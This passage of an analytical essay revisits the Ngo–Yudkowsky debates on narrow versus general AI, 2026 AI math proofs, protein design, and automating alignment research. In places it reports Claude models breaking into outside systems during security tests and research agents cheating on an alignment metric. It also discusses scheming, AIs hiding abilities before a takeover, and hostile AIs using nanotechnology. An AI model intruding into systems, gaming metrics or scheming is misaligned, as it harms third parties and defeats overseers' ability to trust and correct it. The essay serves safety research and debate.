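Yudkowsky's example was the ABC conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of two whole numbers and their sum. He said that if aliens offered an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof, training a shallow prover would be a plausible but not certain way to save the world. He knew of no real pivotal act of this kind, but he would have pursued one even without yet knowing how to build the prover safely. He also thought solving alignment had very little in common with proving the conjecture.

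He considered science more dangerous than proof, partly because people have to understand and judge the results, and partly because the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world. Ngo answered that modelling the world is a matter of degree. Some physics equations are barely distinguishable from mathematics problems, while people moving around in physical bodies are at the other extreme.

In the later conversation, Ngo predicted that mathematics would turn out to be like the board game Go, which AI had mastered with fairly shallow methods. Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go. He would have been very surprised if keeping up with the most advanced human mathematics was harder for AI than developing its own nanotechnology.

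He was more sceptical about science papers. He was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not write reasonable, correct ones, and he thought it unlikely that GPT-5 would if it had GPT-3's design with more layers and more training. He would also have been very surprised if people had managed it within five years through some other use of shallow methods.

Soares wrote that "good" versions of theorem proving and programming were "a hair's breadth away from full AGI already", in a comment that prefaces Yudkowsky's group chat with other researchers from the same month.

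### What AI proved in 2026

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than the number of points. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof.

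By July 2026, somebody using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. Suppose a set of polynomial formulas moves each point to another point, and a particular determinant, calculated from the formulas' rates of change, is the same nonzero number everywhere. According to the conjecture, other polynomial formulas can then reverse the movement. A counterexample is a set of formulas that has such a determinant but sends two different points to the same place. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be unlikely to find it.

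On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

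The November results were general theorems. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The theorem compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, each has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms when written out in full. A shortcut finds the determinant in a few thousand steps, but the theorem shows that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent as tables grow. To prove this, the AI had to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

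On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof fills 175,187 Lean files. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records four computer checks, one with an independently written checker, and none found an error.

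Physics provides a test a little closer to science than mathematics does. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers first appeared wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

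These results fit Ngo's prediction that AI could go beyond human level at proof, and Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would master mathematics before nanotechnology. They don't clearly refute Yudkowsky's forecast about science papers, because he thought mathematics was shallower than science. The physics problems were also well defined, so the model didn't have to decide what to investigate or design an experiment. Protein design is stronger evidence against his forecast, since proteins designed with general GPT-6 models have shown evidence of binding to their targets in laboratory tests.

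### Whether these systems are shallow

The laboratories have published little about how they trained these models, but they describe general models that write out long chains of reasoning and decide which smaller result to try next, rather than the dedicated provers that Ngo and Yudkowsky imagined. Alpöge used an unreleased Anthropic model and, according to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), prompted it patiently. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (December 2026) reports that Google DeepMind used a team of AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, to prove one case of this conjecture in number theory. A model that writes its proof in Lean can also read the error messages and try again, so the checker helps guide the search.

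Under the rough test Ngo and Yudkowsky had agreed on, a shallow system should fail on problems slightly outside its training data. The Riemann hypothesis was much further outside, since nobody had a proof for the model to copy. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls Tao saying in March that a proof would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

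Alpöge's account suggests that Claude helped to find such a connection. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One method, due to Sergei Stepanov, constructs a polynomial that equals zero at every point to be counted. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point is a tenfold zero, there can be at most ten points. Finding repeated zeros requires derivatives, which whole numbers don't have.

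Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. They then considered chaining theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one mathematical setting to another, so that each link would imitate one repetition of a zero. For a sum over the first *X* whole numbers, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* links, or a thousand links for a million numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge saying that this one line would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, about six weeks.

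The proof's length alone, about 17 million lines, is poor evidence that it owes more to an enormous search through known techniques, as in Yudkowsky's imagined ABC prover, than to deep understanding. A first proof can be very long because its author hasn't tidied it up. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify this one greatly, and Rubinstein was already checking a shortened version by 25 November.

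Some mathematicians don't regard proof as the deepest part of their work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls knowing that one of his theorems was true as soon as he conceived it, and expecting the proof to be straightforward. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, reports a colleague's objection that no AI has come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. The objection is a poor reason to dismiss the proof, but it is relevant here because Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that deep thinking includes working out which questions to ask. Alpöge started with a famous question and supplied part of the approach.

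Claude's contribution still looks much deeper than anything GPT-3 could do, and deeper than the shallow prover Yudkowsky described. But there is no agreed way to measure a system's depth from the outside. If people call a system shallow whenever it turns out to be harmless, the claim that deep systems are dangerous becomes untestable.

### A canary or good news

Yudkowsky took the Riemann proof as a serious warning. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as an early sign of dangerously advanced AI. He didn't think the proof could be explained as a famous problem that happened to be easy for AI, as earlier successes might have been. He expected the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million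 tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 15%.

If the type of system matters, this warning can be reconciled with Yudkowsky's 2021 view that a shallow and fairly safe system might prove a famous conjecture. He said then that theorem proving would probably lead to dangerous abilities more slowly if developers kept pattern recognition separate from the search. Developers instead built general models, which also write software and work as agents. The proof is therefore weak evidence about the narrow prover Ngo had hoped for, because nobody used one.

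Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that AI may soon make similar leaps in AI research, but denies that this makes catastrophe more likely. He argues that superhuman research has arrived before broad autonomy in the real world, and considers this lucky because laboratories are training for both. Claude worked on the problem for weeks without breaking into a university's computers to look for somebody else's solution. Nor did it tell Alpöge that the problem was too hard, though he probably wouldn't have known otherwise.

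Claude wanted a proof in Soares's behavioural sense, because it kept working towards one despite many obstacles. This supports his claim that wanting goes with the ability to do long tasks. But Alpöge had chosen the target, and Claude appears to have pursued it without trying to gain power. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a hypothetical AI that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing material to do so. Claude's proof required nothing like this, which is some evidence against the idea that extreme mathematical ability brings extreme ambition. However, Claude had no means of converting the solar system, so the case does not show what an AI with that power would do.

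Good conduct on one project is also weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests in 2026. One commenter on Snider's post questions whether research is so different from real-world autonomy. Another accepts that the proof is excellent news if alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, but suspects that lasting alignment is far harder and may not exist.

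Williams thinks this ability might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so an AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, Soares was wrong to put good theorem proving so close to AGI. It is too early to tell, because Soares's forecast would look right if much more general systems followed within a year or two.

Other forecasts were far off. In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they still expected it around 2035. If people can be this wrong about when such a closely watched ability will arrive, developers can't count on noticing in advance when a useful system is about to become dangerous.

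The proofs have not supplied the pivotal act Yudkowsky was looking for. A more consequential theorem would be P = NP, the claim that computers can quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check, though most experts think it is false. One of Snider's commenters points out that a proof that included a practical method would let an AI solve every mathematical problem that has a checkable proof. But it would give the same power to any developer who learned the method, including reckless ones.

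## Designing molecular nanotechnology as a test of the cognition required

Since nobody knows of a theorem that would end the acute risk period, Ngo and Yudkowsky kept returning to a task in the physical world, designing nanotechnology. By this they meant machinery in which the designer decides where each atom goes. Ordinary chemistry instead mixes many molecules and lets them react wherever they happen to meet. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer K. Eric Drexler calculated how molecular gears, bearings, motors and computers might perform, and how factories made of such parts could build larger products, including more factories.

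Yudkowsky used molecular nanotechnology as his standard example partly because he thought it was powerful enough to disable the world's AI chips. It also suits his argument because a laboratory could develop it without persuading any government, and because hiring more people wouldn't be enough, since nobody knows how to design the machines. Pessimists also cite nanotechnology as a way for a hostile AI to kill people, so in this example the useful skill is also the dangerous one.

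### Doubts about feasibility

Every living cell contains working molecular machines called ribosomes, which follow genetic instructions to join amino acids into proteins. The disputed claim is that engineers could build rigid, diamond-like machines that position atoms mechanically and make a much wider range of products than cells do.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in 2001 that this could not work. He said a machine would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms near a reaction, but the fingers would not fit and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that ribosomes already show a machine can guide reactions. In 2006, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such manufacturing. Nobody has built a factory like the ones in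 *Nanosystems*.

If molecular nanotechnology is impossible, no AI can use it to end the acute risk period, and no hostile AI can use it to kill people. The pessimistic argument would then need a different task. If nanotechnology is possible but extremely hard, an AI could probably overpower people in simpler ways long before it could design nanotechnology, so we would learn little from the example about the weakest system that could help. The example supports the argument best if nanotechnology is too hard for people with specialised tools, but not much harder than that.

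### Why predicting proteins isn't enough

A protein is a chain of amino acids whose folded shape largely determines what it does. AlphaFold 2 predicts this shape from the order of the amino acids. In September 2021, Ngo asked how that problem differs from designing nanotechnology that, say, assembles itself into a computer.

Yudkowsky said that if the two tasks needed the same kinds of thinking, people could perhaps design nanomachines safely with an AlphaFold 3 no more dangerous than AlphaFold 2. He didn't think they could. He recalled that in 2008 some people doubted that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding. He had been confident it could, but admitted he could not have predicted that a program with so little general intelligence would do it by 2021. This precedent is mildly awkward for him, because he had expected a superintelligence to solve protein folding on the way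 to nanotechnology, and the problem turned out not to need one.

In the later conversation, Ngo asked which cognitive steps were missing. Yudkowsky listed discarding the generalisations behind one's earlier answers and even questions, finding new ways to represent a problem, and working out which questions to ask and how to answer them. An AI would have to do this in unfamiliar fields where it would be impractical for developers to simulate a billion training examples. He asked why an AI that powerful would fail to notice that the world contains humans, or to notice itself.

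Ngo compared the finished knowledge to what people know about cars, which have thousands of parts that each do a specific job. He suggested that deep principles had not mattered much for building early engines. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that steam engines did not work until people had the mathematics of heat.

The history of steam power supports each of them in part. Thomas Newcomen's engines began pumping water out of mines in 1712, about 50 years before Joseph Black measured how much heat it takes to turn boiling water into steam. James Watt's far more efficient engine, developed in the 1760s, benefited from careful measurements of heat. But Newcomen could see and handle the parts he was adjusting, and tinkering is much harder with parts the size of molecules.

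Ngo inferred that AlphaFold would do only a very small share of the work, since it can't generate new abstract concepts. Yudkowsky agreed, and Ngo found the argument "fairly persuasive". But Ngo still expected people to find increasingly clever ways to combine narrow systems, such as by training one to make up for a shortage of simulations for another. Yudkowsky answered that if there are too few samples to train the first AI, there are also too few to train an AI that generates samples.

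The discussion made Ngo more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sudden jump in ability, but it also made him expect general intelligence to take longer to arrive, which would leave more time to use narrow AI. He wasn't sure how much of the example's appeal came from an intuition that intelligence is magic.

### The task in five parts

Yudkowsky described science as a mix of some very shallow steps, many medium ones and occasional very deep ones, and said the whole fails if any piece is missing. On this view, a narrow tool could excel at one part of nanotechnology and still leave the whole task out of reach.

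| Part of the task | Do narrow tools do it? | Are cheap training data available? | Does it need a model of people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting structures | Yes, for most proteins; less well for unfamiliar materials | Yes, for proteins | No |
| Designing parts | Yes, for many simple proteins; not for complex machines | For proteins, partly | No, if a person sets the goal |
| Inventing new concepts | No | No | Not directly, but the same general methods could be used to understand people |
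| Choosing experiments | Only within a procedure that people have set up | Very few | A little, if people carry them out |
| Running production | Some steps, such as controlling a machine | Only from existing kinds of factory | Yes, unless people manage it |

Structure prediction had an unusual advantage because biologists had already done the expensive work of collecting the data. AlphaFold 2 learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that they had measured over about five decades and placed in a public archive. No similar archive of working nanomachines can exist until somebody has built some.

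Simulation could in principle replace the archive, because physicists know the equations that govern atoms. But an exact simulation of *n* quantum particles that each have two possible states must track 2ⁿ numbers, which is about 10³⁰ for only 100 particles. Chemists use approximations that take far less computation, though these become less reliable for materials unlike the ones chemists have tested them on.

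### What specialised protein tools have achieved

Proteins are the nearest thing to nanomachines that people can design today. A common task is to design a binder, a protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as a molecule involved in a disease. The hit rate is the share of designs that stick to their target in a laboratory test.

Progress on binders has been fast. Traditional drug discovery screens millions of random compounds and succeeds less than 1% of the time, according to *Latent-X* (2025), which presents one of the newer design models. Early attempts to design binders by computer meant testing 10,000 to 100,000 candidates, whereas recent methods find binders among tens or hundreds. NVIDIA reports that its specialised model Proteina-Complexa had a hit rate of 63.5% on one target and 40% to 50% on kinases, a family of enzymes.

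These tools also bear out Ngo's forecast about combining narrow systems. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing BoltzGen* describes a model that generates designs, along with modules that check, redesign and rank them. The combined system found strong binders even for targets very different from any protein whose bound structure biologists had recorded.

NVIDIA even made training data from predicted structures of single proteins. Many proteins have several compact sections, called domains, that press against one another, and the developers treated neighbouring domains as if one were a binder and the other its target. This is close to what Ngo had suggested, and it worked. The structure predictors had learned from decades of measurements, though, so Yudkowsky's objection still applies to fields without a good first predictor.

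A binder is also much simpler than a machine, because it only has to stick to its target and preferably to nothing else. NVIDIA recorded off-target hits for all 127 targets in one large test, meaning that designs bound proteins they weren't meant for. Designing a protein's shape and its amino-acid sequence together is also still difficult. *SeedProteo* (2025) describes doing this effectively as an open challenge, even though it reports binders that hold their targets extremely tightly.

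### General models enter the same field

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes protein design by a general model, GPT-6.2. The model received the structures of five target proteins and used reasoning and code to design small proteins that would bind to them. For one target, it proposed how the new protein and the target might fit together, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and amino acids that would support this fit. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates to test.

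The protein company Onava made 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate experiments. A Japanese article, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), reports that the successes were also uneven, with 18 hits for one target and only one for another.

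GPT-6 models did better when they started from something that already worked. In a second experiment, they redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound their target.

On a computer test of designing a protein around a fixed structural feature, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8%. This result may deserve less weight than the laboratory results. When OpenAI described GPT-4b micro, an earlier model it had trained specially on proteins, it warned that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value because better scores may not mean better real-world results.

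The 2026 experiments did not cover the whole design process. OpenAI's models are still weak at predicting a complete structure from a sequence, which is AlphaFold's speciality. A useful protein must also pass later tests of stability and safety.

The hit rate matters more for a machine than for a single binder. Suppose a machine has ten parts, and each new design for a part has a 10.9% chance of working, independently of the others. If engineers can test the parts separately, they will need about 92 designs on average, or roughly nine per part. If they can test only complete machines, about one in four billion will work. Narrow tools can therefore achieve a great deal if people can divide a machine into parts and test each one cheaply, but very little otherwise.

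General models are also learning to run the specialised tools. *VibeProteinBench* (2026) compares language models on protein-design tasks with and without such tools. In one task, two models used similar tools to design a protein that had to touch chosen points on a target. DeepSeek-V4-Pro restricted the second tool to writing a sequence for the new protein alone, and passed. Qwen3.5 left out this restriction, got a single sequence covering both the new protein and its target, and failed. Combining narrow tools takes some understanding of what each one does.

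SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that a general OpenAI model excelled at rebuilding published biological AI tools and running protein-design projects. General models can also interpret some experiments. In a test described in eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, Claude Opus 5 used a laboratory's raw instrument files to determine that a compound was 96.4% pure, close to the laboratory's own figure of 96.33%.

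This complicates Ngo's forecast that people would do the work that narrow tools could not, because general models have begun to do it instead. A protein-design tool has no information about its operators, but the language model that runs it may have a great deal, and that model can also write software and pursue a task over many steps.

None of these results involved inventing the sort of concept Yudkowsky had in mind, because people had chosen the targets and already knew what counts as binding. Claude's contribution to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence that a general model can supply new ideas. But Claude could check its proof by computer, while a new idea in nanotechnology might take months of laboratory work to test.

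### An AI that is superhuman at nanotechnology alone

Some optimists hope for an AI that is far better than humans at designing nanotechnology but no better than humans at hacking and persuasion. Sceptics reply that an AI able to design working nanomachines would also be able to break into computers and predict what its operators will do. They assume that these abilities develop together, which the optimists doubt. Some of the optimists still accept that keeping the abilities separate would probably take deliberate effort, such as monitoring the AI's internal activity and steering what it learns.

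Yudkowsky told Ngo that many shallow patterns might add up to a nanoengineer that never learned enough to see "the big picture containing humans". He called this one of the more plausible miracles that anyone could specify in advance, but he didn't expect it to happen. He also pointed out that when AI masters a task surprisingly early, the task has usually turned out to need less depth than people thought. He argued that there will always be some surprises like this, but that doesn't make nanotechnology likely to be one of them.

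Drexler sees less need for a single system that understands the whole project. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that many AI services, each with a limited job, could together do advanced engineering.

The order of events since 2021 partly supports the optimists. Specialised systems could predict protein structures and design binders years before general models became competitive at binder design. But the narrow systems succeeded where people had plenty of data and a clear way to score the results. Nobody has built a narrow tool that invents the concepts for a new field of engineering or decides which experiments would reveal them. General models look likely to do those parts of the task first, as Yudkowsky expected.

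### Replacing nanotechnology with ordinary engineering

Suppose the decisive invention were instead a tamper-resistant chip that reports how much computing it does, so that inspectors could enforce a treaty on AI. This would be difficult to build, but engineers already have the main concepts and thousands of earlier designs to learn from, and they can test many components separately. People with narrow AI tools could probably do most of the work. The example would then give little support to premise 3, though the chip would be useless unless governments required companies to install it.

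The example is therefore persuasive largely because the task needs new concepts, has few examples to learn from and offers few easy tests. A task can lose these features over time. No number of 16th-century physicians could have designed an mRNA vaccine, but in 2020 researchers designed one against Covid-19 within days of receiving the virus's genome. Better protein tools could make parts of nanotechnology routine in the same way, leaving the AI that finished the job with less new thinking to do than Yudkowsky assumed in 2021.

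## Whether alignment research needs a dangerous AI

Early in his first conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo proposed alignment research as a pivotal act, with an AI making progress faster than people can. The work happens on computers and requires no new kind of factory. The AI also wouldn't have to solve alignment completely, because later, better-aligned AIs could do the rest. If a harmless AI could do this work and the work were enough, the pessimistic argument would fail.

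But the proposed research would not stop a developer who ignored its results. It would end the acute risk period only if every developer adopted them, or if somebody used them to build an aligned AI strong enough to protect the world from the others. Ngo acknowledged that he hadn't been very specific about what the AI would do, and that he was quite uncertain about the geopolitics.

### Yudkowsky's objection

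Yudkowsky replied that an AI would need to be extremely well aligned before anyone could trust it with this task, so it would make more sense to do some other pivotal act first. He judged tasks partly by their subject matter, because an AI that understands certain subjects can easily find harmful strategies. To solve alignment, he thought, an AI would have to write AI code, which could help it build a more powerful successor, and model human psychology in great detail, which could help it manipulate its operators.

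Ngo thought these subjects seemed less dangerous because the AI would be solving intellectual problems, not trying to achieve outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output affects the world, whatever the programmers call the task. Ngo also regarded alignment as a particularly hard scientific problem. Yudkowsky accepted this description only in the sense that alignment has some science in it.

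Asking an AI to work out how to align powerful AIs is also circular, because people would need to align the helper before they could trust its help. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, saying that an AI of merely human ability couldn't solve the problem, and that nobody should trust one cleverer than humanity's geniuses until somebody has solved it.

*If anyone builds it everyone will plausibly be fine* quotes this passage and rejects the claim that the AI must be cleverer than any human. It argues that developers need agents they can trust with machine-learning projects that would take a person a year. *Can an AI do our alignment homework for us* is more doubtful and suggests that AI can do alignment research only if people could already have done it without AI.

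### Carlsmith's alignment MVP

This circularity is a problem only if the helper is as hard to align as the superintelligence it helps with. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that it probably isn't. He calls the helper an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. An alignment MVP is an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

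If people could work out how to align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also build an alignment MVP, because an aligned superintelligence would count as one. The MVP approach can therefore work whenever the humans-only approach can. It might also work when the humans-only approach can't, if people can align an expert-level AI but nothing stronger without help. This answers the "homework" objection as a matter of logic, but Yudkowsky could accept the reasoning and reply that neither approach can work.

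Carlsmith also expects that any AI able to escape human control permanently would be capable of first-rate alignment research, because it would eventually have to solve alignment to ensure that its successors shared its goals. So somebody would probably have an AI capable of this research for at least some time before a takeover. The argument gives little basis for estimating how long, and nobody could do much in a few weeks.

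Christiano gives reasons to expect a longer period in which AIs can help with alignment research but can't yet take over. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he predicts that AIs will be able to propose ideas, notice problems with them and suggest changes well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He doubts that an AI would hide its abilities until it was ready to strike, since developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things and training would select against one that held back. He therefore expects that an AI able to design nanotechnology would have predecessors that had done something slightly less impressive. Since 2022, AIs have started to contribute to alignment research while still far from able to take over, which fits his prediction of gradual progress.

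An alignment MVP may also need less agency than its job suggests. Alignment research has a distant aim, but each AI working on it could have a much nearer one, such as finishing today's experiment. Carlsmith also questions how much an AI needs to know about its own situation to study another model's internals. He contrasts this with a view he labels "if science then scheming", where scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing other aims. On this view, an AI that does serious science as well as the best humans will start to ask what it really wants, and will then turn against people who want something else. Carlsmith points out that this view makes strong predictions about which kinds of science AIs can do without scheming, so observing AIs do science could provide evidence against it.

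Carlsmith concedes part of Yudkowsky's point about dangerous subjects, agreeing that alignment research involves more psychology, game theory and computer security than a narrower science would. But he replies that general models have already been trained on internet text about all of these subjects, so using the models for another job would not keep that material out of their training. He thinks the extra risk is worth taking. His reply works for general models, but an AI trained only on biology would still have the advantage Yudkowsky described, since it would not have learned these subjects.

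### What the work requires

Alignment research includes jobs that require very different abilities. The most routine is engineering, where an AI has to write the code for an experiment, start the training runs and fix whatever breaks. It must plan over hours or days and get around obstacles, as any coding agent does, but it doesn't need new ideas about minds or a view on what alignment is. People can usually tell whether the code works.

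Experiments with a clear measure of success require more of an AI. If the aim is to reduce how often a model lies on a standard test, for example, the AI has to think of possible causes, try changes to the training and keep those that improve the score. This is a search over outcomes, as premise 3 predicts, but the outcome is a number on a computer. A strong search may find ways to cheat, which is an alignment failure, though usually a much smaller one than an attempt to take power.

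Many experiments have no single score but still produce evidence that limits what a reasonable person can conclude. Researchers found, for example, that training a language model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated conversations. They can test any explanation of this by changing the code or the model and checking whether the result matches what the explanation predicts. Carlsmith compares such work to biology or physics, with the advantage that AI experiments run at computer speed and researchers can inspect every part of the model.

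Carlsmith calls work conceptual when people have to judge it without a decisive experiment or proof. It includes deciding which dangers to prepare for, and whether evidence from weak models will still apply to strong ones. Einstein's relativity took originality but doesn't count as conceptual, because people could check its mathematics and predictions. Conceptual alignment research comes closest to what Yudkowsky fears, since it may require new abstractions about minds, goals and strategy. It is also where people are worst at recognising good answers. Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky's complaint that effective altruists spent ten years unable to tell whether he or Christiano was right, although both were honest humans.

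Carlsmith would therefore automate the empirical work first and use it to find out how far people can trust AI with the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find ones they had missed. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. To learn how a model behaves on problems nobody can grade, they could train it on easy problems and check whether it stays reliable on harder ones that they can still grade.

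He is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't take major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. If so, fairly limited AIs could do much of the work leading to the MVP. Otherwise, people will have to supply the missing concepts themselves or rely on an AI whose reasoning they can't properly judge.

### What AI researchers have achieved

AI agents have already done well at alignment research with a clear measure. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reported an experiment in which a weak model taught a stronger one. This is a stand-in for the future problem of people supervising AIs more capable than themselves. The measure was the "performance gap recovered":

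PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and the student could score 80% with ideal training, a student that reaches 65% has a PGR of 0.25.

Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. Each copy had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, and they shared a forum. Together they worked 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

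The result is impressive but narrow. The models were small, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported in its headline that the gains vanished in production. The agents also cheated in ways the experimenters had not expected. Anthropic still concluded that automated research is already practical when people can grade the outcome, and that the main bottleneck is shifting to designing good tests.

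In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* described a broader experiment. Agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known failures, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards). The agents changed how a model was trained, measured the effect on fixed benchmarks, and checked that the model kept its other abilities. The best fix for deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in a separate audit that used longer conversations.

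The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. But each person had at most eight hours to develop one idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents could try repeatedly. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the value of running many experiments than for the agents having better ideas. Giving the agents the human ideas to start with did not improve their results, which suggests that they needed little guidance on this kind of task.

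*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), published at the end of October, found that people still played a pivotal role in directing research agents, particularly in coming up with ideas. This seems to conflict with the August study, but the agents in *Aligning Autoresearch* were creating benchmarks, while those in the August study were trying to score well on benchmarks that people had already chosen. Deciding what to measure is closer to conceptual work, so both results fit Carlsmith's expectation about which parts of alignment research AI will take over first.

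Anthropic's public statements suggest a similar division of labour. The company's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* presents automation as a way for safety research to keep pace "as AI begins to build itself". In the published experiments, Anthropic let Claude choose and test methods, while people chose the problem and the measure of success. Claude did a substantial part of the research, but it did not decide whether a new model was safe.

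*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, supports handing more alignment research to AI. But it accepts that developers have to align the automated researcher first, which might require solving some of the hard problems they wanted it to solve. Whether they are caught in Yudkowsky's circle therefore depends on whether those problems arise before they have a good enough automated researcher.

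The essay's author worries most about training AIs to influence the world over long periods. For instance, an AI trained to run a profitable business learns that gathering resources and influence helps. In early 2024 the author put the chance that this sort of training would be a catastrophic problem at 20% to 25%, and in late 2025 thought developers had hardly begun such training. A research agent that practises on week-long experiments has less use for influence, so it might become a good researcher without developing this problem. But companies also want AIs that can run businesses, and they may train one general model to do both.

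### Whether original research needs reflection

So far, people have told the agents what counts as success, but Soares is concerned about what happens when nobody can. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, he grants that a shallow imitator could analyse 1,000 neurons in an AI the way a human team had analysed ten. He thinks deciding what to do next is harder and depends on the habit of asking what the project is for.

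Soares thinks the habit of asking what one's research is for is hard to contain. People who ask this sometimes realise that they cared less about their original goal than they thought. An AI that reconsiders its aims in this way could end up with aims its developers never intended. A later reviewer of the discussion offers some personal support for this, recalling that working on alignment had led them to reflect a lot on their own values.

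Karnofsky disagreed. He could imagine an AI that was stupid in many ways and never changed its aims through reflection, but still did excellent alignment research. He didn't think Soares's view was absurd, and said someone who had thought about it in much more detail might reasonably be 70% confident in it. Soares's own confidence came partly from an imaginary game in which he would describe a way for a trained AI to go wrong, an opponent would name training data that would have corrected it, and he would look for another way. Each man expected to win this game, so it does little to settle their disagreement.

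Karnofsky and Soares did better at naming evidence that could change their minds. Karnofsky thought Soares should reconsider if AIs trained by roughly the methods of 2023, and still silly in important ways, became the main contributors to good alignment papers without causing a catastrophe. He listed existing papers as a standard and said that matching the weaker ones would be enough, provided the AI was really wrestling with the problem. Karnofsky would reconsider his own view if AIs often led work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable in alignment. Soares liked the attempt to be explicit but doubted the signal would be clear, because he thought much of the alignment work that other people admired was hopeless.

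The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the question. The August experiment produced useful alignment research and no disaster, as Karnofsky had hoped. But people had defined the problems and the scoring, so Soares could say that the agents never reached the point where reflection is necessary. AI has also made major discoveries in mathematics but has produced no equally deep result in alignment. That gap gives Soares some support, but the fact that mathematics has proof checkers and alignment doesn't would explain it just as well.

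### How the plan could fail without any scheming

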